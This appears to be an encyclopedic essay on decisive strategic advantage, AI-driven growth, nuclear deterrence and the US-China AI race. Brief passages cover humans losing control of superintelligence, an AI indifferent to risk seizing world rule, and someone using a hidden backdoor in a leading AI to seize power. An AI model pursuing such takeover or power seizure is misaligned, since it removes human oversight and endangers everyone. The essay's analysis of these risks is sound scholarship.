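# Decisive Strategic Advantage, Offense-Dominant Weapons and Conflict Between AI-Enabled Superpowers

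## Two nuclear powers and rapidly improving AI

A state holds a decisive strategic advantage when its lead over every rival is large enough for it to impose its will on them and keep that position. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) and international security use the term when discussing the risk that one country could use advanced AI to grow so much faster than its rival that the rival would eventually have to obey it. This risk concerns AI-enabled superpowers, which are states that can develop the most capable AI systems and apply them at scale in their economies and armed forces. In 2026 there are two, the United States and China, and both have nuclear weapons.

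In the simplest version of the case, two nuclear-armed states have economies of equal size. One of them hands most of its scientific research to AI systems, and later much of its factory work to robots that those systems direct. Its economy begins to grow by 30 percent a year, while the other's continues to grow by 3 percent. These rates are illustrations, not forecasts. After ten years, the faster-growing state produces about ten times as much as its rival. It could then spend 3 percent of its output on its armed forces and still outspend the rival if the rival spent 30 percent.

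Yet nobody has taken anything from the slower state. It is about a third richer than when the decade began, and it still has its nuclear weapons. When, if ever, could the faster state dominate it despite those weapons? And what would make the slower state's leaders fight, knowing that they or both sides could lose?

### Two hypotheses about very fast growth

No large economy has sustained growth of 30 percent a year. The case rests on two hypotheses about how AI could bring it about.

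An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI. Human researchers still direct most of that work, and their number is limited. Once AI systems could do it as well as the best researchers, a developer could run thousands of copies at once to build a better system, which would then do the next round of research faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* how AI could also improve the chips it runs on and the capacity to mass-produce them. The process might begin around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and lead to superintelligence, which would be far more capable. Because the remaining problems tend to get harder, progress would speed up only if each improvement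 accelerated research by more than the added difficulty slowed it. Otherwise, progress would slow down and eventually stop.

An industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, is rapid growth in production once robots and AI can build more robots and factories. A country today can build new plants quickly, but it cannot double its workforce in a year, so labor limits how much the new plants produce. Machines that did the mining, smelting, assembly and construction would remove that limit. If these machines could double in number every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years. Limits on energy, minerals and construction time would slow this growth, probably well before it reached that point. This matters for military power because a better missile or drone design is of little use until somebody manufactures it in large numbers.

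Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They note that the expected date has moved much closer since. More than half the respondents also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. These are forecasts of something none of the respondents has observed. People who study how organizations adopt technology object that even a brilliant idea has to pass through procurement, production and training before it changes anything. Rendall and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks could hold growth back, and they expect economic effects comparable to the scientific ones only if AI overcomes physical resource constraints. They also think the work AI coding agents already do for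 AI engineers is arguably an early stage of the research loop.

### Anarchy, the security dilemma and deterrence

Suppose the faster state promises, early in the decade, that it will never use its growing power against the slower one. Inside a country, someone who doubts a promise can ask for a contract that courts and police can enforce. States have no equivalent. Political scientists call this anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states, not chaos or constant violence. States keep most of their treaties, but they do so because it suits them or because other states can punish a breach. The United Nations cannot enforce a promise between great powers such as the United States and China, since each can veto action by its Security Council. If a state will soon be ten times as productive as any other, whether it keeps its promise therefore depends only on whether its future leaders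 want to.

Without an enforcer, each state must protect itself, and the steps it takes can frighten other states. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. For example, a government may build a missile shield only to keep its cities safe. But a working shield would also let it attack without fear of retaliation, so its rival builds more missiles. The first government takes the new missiles as proof that it needed the shield. Both sides are now less safe, even though neither wanted to attack.

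Robert Jervis, who developed the idea of the security dilemma in the 1970s, argued that it is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. The same data center can design medicines or weapons, and satellite images would not show which. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same facts and disagree about which is stronger, and each might enter a war expecting to win.

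Some scholars think this account gives too much weight to weapons and geography. Alexander Wendt has argued that anarchy produces the spiral only when governments have come to distrust each other so deeply that they assume the worst. On his view, what leaders say about a rival is part of the danger, which is relevant to talk of an AI race.

Nuclear deterrence is the main reason why a tenfold lead in output might still not be enough for domination. A state deters an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack is worth. A state with only conventional weapons usually has to hold its ground to do that much harm, but a state with nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities with a small number of warheads. Having a larger economy offers little protection against such an attack.

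A nuclear arsenal of any size deters an attacker only if some of its weapons would survive an opening strike. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Governments protect this capability by keeping some missiles on vehicles that move around and others in submarines that are very hard to find. The attacker must also believe that the defender's leaders would give the order to retaliate. This is easier to believe when an army is closing in on their capital than when the attacker is demanding a trade concession or an uninhabited island.

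Faster science could disturb this arrangement, for example by making submarines easier to find. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that a century of military science arrives every decade. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. A state can therefore lose confidence in its warheads even if it keeps all of them. The tenfold figure is an assumption, chosen to show what acceleration would mean for military planning, and the same AI might well help submarines to hide.

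### Threatened holdings and unequal shares

At the end of the decade, the slower state in the example produces a third more than it used to, but about 97 percent of all the growth has gone to its rival. Two common explanations of why its leaders might go to war over this differ on which fact makes the situation dangerous.

One explanation is that leaders fight when they expect someone to take their state's existing holdings, meaning its territory, population, wealth, independence and system of government. On this account, the 97 percent would not in itself be a reason for war. If the slower state could be confident of keeping its land, institutions and modest prosperity, its leaders would have little reason to risk nuclear war over wealth that neither side had ten years earlier. Very fast growth might even reduce tensions, and Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that scarcity would largely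 disappear as a source of conflict.

The other explanation is based on the resource share, the fraction of new wealth, energy, territory or computing power that each side obtains. It assumes that leaders care about relative gains, or how much their state gains compared with its rival. A state that grows by a third while its neighbor grows more than tenfold is in a weaker position in a dispute between them, because military strength depends on what the other side can field. It also loses status and influence over third countries. On this account, an unequal division is enough to cause conflict even if nobody threatens what the slower state already has. Rendall and colleagues trace the idea that uneven growth leads to war back to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta.

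The explanations overlap when getting a small share of new resources now would leave a state unable to defend its holdings later, but they imply different remedies. If the cause is threatened holdings, the slower state needs guarantees that it will keep what it has. Those guarantees would not satisfy it if the cause is unequal shares, and the faster state would then have to divide the gains or slow down.

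### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

The questions are topical because American leaders describe AI as a race with a winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's line from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He repeated the claim on 3 December in a post defending the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to O Liberal's *Trump defende CEO da Nvidia e pede fim de investigação*. The next day he told reporters that the microchip was the most powerful weapon in the world and that the United States was ahead of China, according to *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

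The December remarks were about a race for "superintelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind. They show that he expects leadership in AI to settle who prevails, but not that Washington has set out to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body, did recommend something close to that in 2024, when it proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But the government has loosened its export controls on advanced chips several times, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

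Trump has made mixed statements about cooperating with China on AI. In September, just after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said that he would rather not work with China on it. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he explained, in an Al Jazeera report that ChinaTechNews.com republished as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary said that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) observes that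 China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

In public, Xi argues for sharing AI. In July he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran reported. At the business summit before the APEC meeting, he called for closer cooperation on AI, according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). He also called for "an equality-based and orderly multipolar world", according to the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026). One would also expect these positions from the country that is behind, since open access helps it catch up.

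Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is itself racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt it. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, finds that Chinese officials are intent on spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. The October guidelines from the Communist Party leadership and the State Council partly fit that description. According to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, they combine wider use of AI in industry with systems for monitoring risk, but also call for technological self-reliance and faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies.

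Most of this evidence concerns what China says and does in public, so it would not reveal a secret program. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and judges that Chinese firms have come to expect AGI but not yet superintelligence. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down and may represent only the journal's view, but it makes it hard to argue that the idea is unknown in official Beijing. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if American leaders keep insisting that a race is on.

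The belief in a race already shapes American policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes often hearing the argument that the United States should slow AI down but cannot unless China does, and that it expects China will not. A larger lead might leave room to slow down safely. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when he asked people in Washington who favored widening the gap how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones by months throughout the previous year, and the proposed policies implied only that a larger lead was always better.

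## What counts as a decisive strategic advantage

One possible answer to Qian's question in Washington is that a country is far enough ahead once it has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace's chapter summary, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom was asking whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it would shape the future alone, so the holder could be a company, a government or an AI system acting for itself. The holder could use the advantage to form what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world, but would not have to.

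*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes a later definition from a paper by Coates. On this definition, a state with a DSA can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely. This makes permanence explicit and covers trade and diplomacy as well as war. According to Patell and Guest, Coates thinks a country would probably not gain a DSA merely by being the only one with powerful AI, because the technical conditions are too demanding. They listed Coates's paper as forthcoming in February 2026, and it does not appear to have come out since, so outsiders cannot yet check the reasoning.

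Other experts disagree with Coates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts published statements by researchers, company heads and others into three groups. Followers of the "dominance doctrine" expect whoever first builds superintelligence to gain a DSA. They reason that an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into one that keeps growing. The leader would then have its AI design and mass-produce weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defenses and cyberweapons that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. With these weapons, it could neutralize its opponents using few resources and shut down their AI programs.

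People who hold the "extinction doctrine" mostly accept this forecast of rapid progress, but they think humans would lose control of the superintelligence, in which case no state would hold the advantage. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these positions. Their survey describes opinions and cannot settle whether a DSA is possible. It does show that the dominance doctrine consists of several separate claims, and a country could complete the early steps but fail at the last.

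### Four tests

It is hard to check an actual lead against a phrase like "world domination". It is easier to ask whether a state passes four tests:

- Power: it can defeat or coerce every rival.
- Cost: it can do so at a cost it would accept.
- Durability: its rivals cannot undo the advantage.
- Awareness: it can see that it has the advantage.

A state that can beat some rivals but not all of them does not have a decisive strategic advantage. The faster-growing state in the earlier example might overwhelm the slower one and still have to bargain with a third nuclear power. Winning battles is also not enough if the defeated government refuses to comply. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a less demanding standard, under which the holder must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. The holder could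 leave a large, hostile country's schools and courts alone, but it would have to find and close every serious AI laboratory there.

Pimpale also separates capabilities that a state can reveal from those it has to hide. A state can threaten others with nuclear weapons because the weapons still work after the enemy learns of them. If it threatened to use malware already planted in the enemy's command network, the enemy would look for it and remove it. Such a weapon helps in a surprise attack but is of little use for coercion.

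Patell and Guest hold that a state has a DSA only if the harm it expects from retaliation falls below a disastrous level. A state that could win only by losing its own cities would not meet this condition. In the podcast episode *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two guests, who work on security and technology policy, consider a country whose AI gives it a first strike that is 95 percent effective. If the victim had 600 warheads, roughly the number outside analysts credited to China in 2025, 30 would survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think most leaders would refuse that gamble. Whether AI could do much better than 95 percent is a separate technical question.

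An advantage is not durable if rivals can catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that a country with very advanced AI might dominate one that has only today's AI, but doubts that it would dominate one whose AI is slightly behind. A rival with good enough spies and people able to run and improve the model could also close the gap by stealing its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes that the size of the gap matters, and that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States a decisive advantage.

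Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that the gap would widen by itself. Bostrom similarly argued that if progress is accelerating steeply, a project that starts only slightly later may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The disagreement is largely about how fast AI would improve. Pimpale expects that with current methods AI would take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, which would give several projects time to advance together.

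Even a temporary lead could count as durable if the holder used it to stop its rivals from catching up. A two-year lead is enough if the leader is able and willing to shut down every competing program in that time without unacceptable losses. Amadori and colleagues point to a different danger from inside the leading state. Whoever controlled the AI system, or had hidden a backdoor in it, might be able to seize power and would then hold the state's advantage.

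A state with a decisive strategic advantage must also know that it has one, because a government that is unsure whether it would survive the attempt is in no position to impose its will. Neither Bostrom nor Coates mentions this condition, and one could object that a state either has the advantage or does not, whatever its leaders believe. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, notes that nobody can test a first strike or a malware campaign on the real target, so near-certainty is very hard to reach.

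The government also has to judge how far its rival has come. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test. Some senior officials in Washington still doubted that the American monopoly was over, according to the Modern War Institute. A breakthrough inside a rival's data center would leave no debris. The most dangerous mistake would be for a government to believe falsely that it had a DSA, because it might then start a war it could not win.

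### Superiority, hegemony, monopoly and mutual destruction

Military superiority is much more common than a DSA, and it often fails to make other states obey. The United States had far more firepower than North Vietnam, yet it withdrew in 1973 because it was unwilling to make the sacrifices that victory would have required. For this reason, some authors use narrower terms, such as Katzke and Futerman's "decisive military advantage". A state could also gain a decisive economic advantage, far outproducing its rivals, without being able to command any of them.

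Under hegemony, most states follow the leading state's rules because the rules benefit them or because refusing would hurt them, but they can still refuse. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's military command and told American forces to leave its territory. They left within about a year, whereas a United States with a DSA in Coates's sense could have kept them there despite France's objection.

A technological monopoly means only that nobody else has the technology. How much power it gives the holder depends on what the technology can do, how much of it the holder can produce and how long others need to copy it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it also depends on the period, since a technology that would have let its holder dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

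According to the same entry, domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the holder might also have to be safe from future attacks. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but neither could dominate the other. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) uses a separate term, major strategic advantage, for an advantage "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A state or an AI system could have a major strategic advantage without being able to dominate anyone.

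### The nuclear monopoly and the 1990s

From July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents this monopoly as an unused chance to become an unchallengeable global government. Whether the United States had that chance depends on what its arsenal could do.

America's atomic arsenal was small at first. According to figures the government later declassified, it held nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947, fifty in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The early bombs were stored in parts, and about forty specialists needed roughly two days to assemble one. Only a few dozen aircraft could carry them.

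In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the existing war plan, which called for atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected that if every bomb hit its target, the attacks would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war it had just won. The committee did not expect the Soviet government to fall or surrender, and it thought Soviet troops would still be able to advance into Western Europe and the Middle East.

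This estimate helps settle an argument among readers of KatjaGrace's summary. JoshuaFox suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the enemy was off balance. Lumifer answers that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's findings support Lumifer.

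Some people nevertheless wanted to start a preventive war, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, before the monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances build atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Pimpale notes that senior officers were among the advocates, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Much of the public advocacy came only after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel peace in a speech that the Truman administration disowned.

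The official American proposal was the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet government expected other members to outvote it and rejected the plan.

Washington did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute to ethical, political and normative constraints. Another explanation is that an attack would not have worked. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of April 1950, gave both reasons. It called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans and predicted that the Soviet leadership would not capitulate and could still take most of Eurasia. American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested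 one the following month.

Military weakness probably explains more than moral restraint does about why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly. While a Soviet bomb was still years away, the United States had too few weapons to win a war with them. By the time it had more, the monopoly was almost over. Restraint explains more in the early 1950s. By 1953 the American stockpile exceeded a thousand weapons and the Soviet Union could do comparatively little damage to American cities, yet both Truman and Eisenhower decided against preventive war. Even then, a war would have exposed Western Europe to the Soviet army. The United States probably never had a DSA in these years, so they are weak evidence about how a state with one would behave.

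American primacy in the 1990s looked more complete. The Soviet Union had broken up, no rival alliance existed and the United States produced about a quarter of the world's output. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hopes that democracies could use AI to reach an "eternal 1991". But Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, so Washington could not have forced it to give up anything vital without unacceptable losses. American pressure also failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. China's economy kept growing quickly, helped by trade with the United States. The United States was a hegemon, but other countries could reduce its lead, and over the following decades China did.

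### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it. He thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to use one to form a singleton. Larks, a reader of KatjaGrace's summary, illustrates one reason. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline, while an AI that was indifferent to risk might accept.

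Pimpale argues that the definition should include a state's willingness to use its advantage. He gives the example of a biological weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a chosen few. A terrorist group might use it, but a democracy never would, so it can hardly give the democracy an advantage. The requirement that losses be acceptable already covers this case, because a democracy would regard those deaths as unacceptable. The harder case is a state that could dominate its rivals with few losses but whose present leaders do not want to. Under Pimpale's definition, it would have no DSA until its leaders changed their minds. Its rivals would have to treat it as a threat before then, since they might be unable to resist once its leaders did.

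A state with the advantage could also change how other states behave without threatening them. After 1945, for example, Finland kept its democracy but avoided policies that Moscow might object to, often before Moscow had said anything, even though the Soviet Union did not have a DSA. IAPS counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party loses power or if China merely stops being a great power, and the second outcome could follow from American growth alone.

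A rival that fears the advantage has to decide whether to resist before the other side obtains it. Patell and Guest model this choice, and they call it "trampling" when a country uses a DSA to threaten another's survival. The rival can fight now and suffer a loss *c*, or wait and suffer a larger loss *V* if the leader later tramples it. If the chance of being trampled is *p*, the average loss from waiting is *p* × *V*, so fighting is better when *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as a war now, the rival does better to fight whenever the chance is above 10 percent.

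In this model, the leading state may sincerely promise restraint, and *p* is the chance that it becomes aggressive by the time it has the DSA. New leaders may have different goals, or overwhelming power may tempt the existing ones. A DSA in Coates's sense would last indefinitely, far longer than the eight years that American presidents can normally serve.

The model also assumes that the DSA will arrive, which a real rival government would doubt. Suppose it saw a 50 percent chance that a DSA is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 20 percent chance that the United States would then use it for trampling. The overall chance of trampling would be 5 percent, and the rival would wait. It would also hesitate if fighting now meant nuclear war, because *c* might then be nearly as large as *V*. Patell and Guest think some governments might risk nuclear escalation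 anyway if they believed their country's survival was at stake. Such a government would act on its own estimates, so it might attack to prevent a DSA that the United States was never going to obtain.

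## How a lead in resources could become decisive

A rival deciding whether to fight or wait needs some idea of how likely a decisive strategic advantage is. The economic case for expecting one assumes that AI raises the rate of growth, that the leading country then outgrows all others, that its rivals cannot catch up quickly enough by copying its technology or buying what they need, and that the leader can turn the extra output into usable power in time. If any of these assumptions is false, the leader may become very rich and still be unable to coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

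### What a one-year lead is worth

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, but one is a year behind. If both grow by 3 percent a year, the leader produces 1.03 times as much as the follower, and if both grow by 100 percent, it produces twice as much. Faster growth makes a year's head start a larger advantage, but the ratio stays constant over time as long as growth is exponential.

Under superexponential growth, the ratio rises. The simplest example is hyperbolic growth, in which an economy that has doubled in size also grows twice as fast. If *Y* is output, *t* is time and *a* is a constant, then

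d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*²

The solution is *Y* = 1/(*a*(*T* − *t*)), where *T* is the date at which the curve would become infinite. The follower reaches every point on the curve one year later, so its output is 1/(*a*(*T* + 1 − *t*)). Dividing the leader's output by the follower's gives the ratio between them:

(*T* + 1 − *t*)/(*T* − *t*)

| Time left before *T* | Time until the leader's output next doubles | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's share of the total |
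|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 4.5 years | 1.11 | 53% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2 | 67% |
| 0.1 years | 18 days | 11 | 92% |
| 0.01 years | less than 2 days | 101 | 99% |

The follower is one year behind in every row. The ratio rises from one row to the next because the leader's economy grows more during that year.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought researcher Tom Davidson explains why growth might follow a curve of this kind. If robots merely copied themselves, an industrial explosion would produce steady exponential growth. The growth rate would rise if the expanding workforce of robots and AI also kept improving the technology. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

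Growth would stop following the curve well before *T* because of physical limits. In the last row of the table, the whole economy, including its mines, power stations and factories, doubles in less than two days. Ore takes time to dig up and ship, concrete takes time to set, and all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat that it has to get rid of. Growth would eventually reach a maximum rate set by how quickly machines can build more machines.

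Once both countries had reached that top speed, they would grow exponentially again, and a leader with a one-year head start would stay ahead by one year's growth. The ratio of its output to the other country's would therefore depend on how many times output doubled in a year. The ratio would settle at 2 if output doubled once a year, 16 if it doubled every three months, and about 4,000 if it doubled every month. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but estimates that soon after AGI the stock of physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, a one-year lead would give the leader two-thirds of the combined output, which is far from domination.

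### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

AI has not sharply accelerated growth in any country's output. If it is going to, the acceleration should appear first in AI research. The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on its own index of benchmark scores (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

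METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, and it tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. AI was still working mainly as an assistant, and METR cautioned that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

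The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks with clear answers, on which AI may improve faster than on messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

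Anthropic's earlier estimates of the speedup were below a sustained doubling. In September, it estimated a speedup of 1.5 or more in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

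Numbers from inside the company are much larger. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Anthropic has also reported that its developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

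Even a true doubling of the pace would not be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1 percent. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities.

Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI makes research 0.8 percent more productive, and 1 percent more research makes the next AI 0.6 percent better. Multiplying the two effects gives 0.48, so an initial improvement of 1 percent leads to a further 0.48 percent, then 0.23 percent, and so on, for a total of just under 2 percent. This feedback nearly doubles the initial improvement, but the gains shrink toward zero unless something else improves AI again. The process would sustain itself only if the product were 1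 or more.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam similarly estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's later finding is consistent with the loops getting stronger, but a single doubling cannot show whether they will become strong enough to sustain an acceleration. METR saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress within a year, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

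Another reason for caution is that companies cannot keep tripling their chip purchases for long unless AI raises the output that pays for them. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. METR ruled out an acceleration in Anthropic's training compute but did not rule out continued growth. If purchases slowed before AI raised output, AI's own contribution to research would have to make up for the slower growth in computing power.

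This evidence gives some support to the premise that AI raises growth, at least in AI research, but much less to the premise that one country will pull away. American companies compete closely with one another, and Chinese models have recently trailed theirs by months. At ordinary rates of economic growth, a six-month lag amounts to a percent or two of output, but if the leading economy doubled every month, the same lag would make its output 64 times as large as its rival's.

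### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

In the hyperbolic equation, each country's growth depends only on its own output, as if it did not trade. Countries that trade share the benefits of growth, so Davidson argues that the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off while everyone had the same AI, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So to outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would have to begin with more than half of world output.

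Davidson thinks one country could come to produce more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already do. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States alone from about a quarter to around 70 percent. (This works if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole world produces.) China might also pass 50 percent if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required an enormous industrial build-up.

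However, no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and on factories in Taiwan. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in under two years. Being able to manage without trade would also give it more bargaining power, so it might get trade terms that preserved its lead. Or it could become self-sufficient gradually, accepting slower growth in the meantime.

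His example assumes that both sides lose the same fraction of their output. If the leader had 70 percent of world output and lost four-fifths of it, while the others lost half of theirs, its output would end up slightly smaller than theirs. Whether the United States could withstand a break would depend on how many essential goods only foreigners could make at the time.

A bloc of allies would also risk splitting. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control an equal part of the economy. Fifty-one of them could join together and outgrow the other forty-nine. But then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so people who foresaw this might refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, might hold a bloc together. The risk would be lower for a single country, because its government could stop part of its economy from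 breaking away.

### Whether rivals could copy the leader

Davidson takes one objection most seriously, which is technological diffusion, the spread of technology from inventors to imitators. In the twentieth century Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing techniques. AI spreads in similar ways. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that results improved with the computing power used per answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any AI they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy.

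Commercial interests would help the technology spread. Advanced AI would supply abundant thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell their AI to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany, whose factories would build the new robots. These robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. If the US government banned the sales, American companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

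Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States in its present form would make this effort, since it would have to make itself poorer for a time and shut out other democracies. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might make it. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc.

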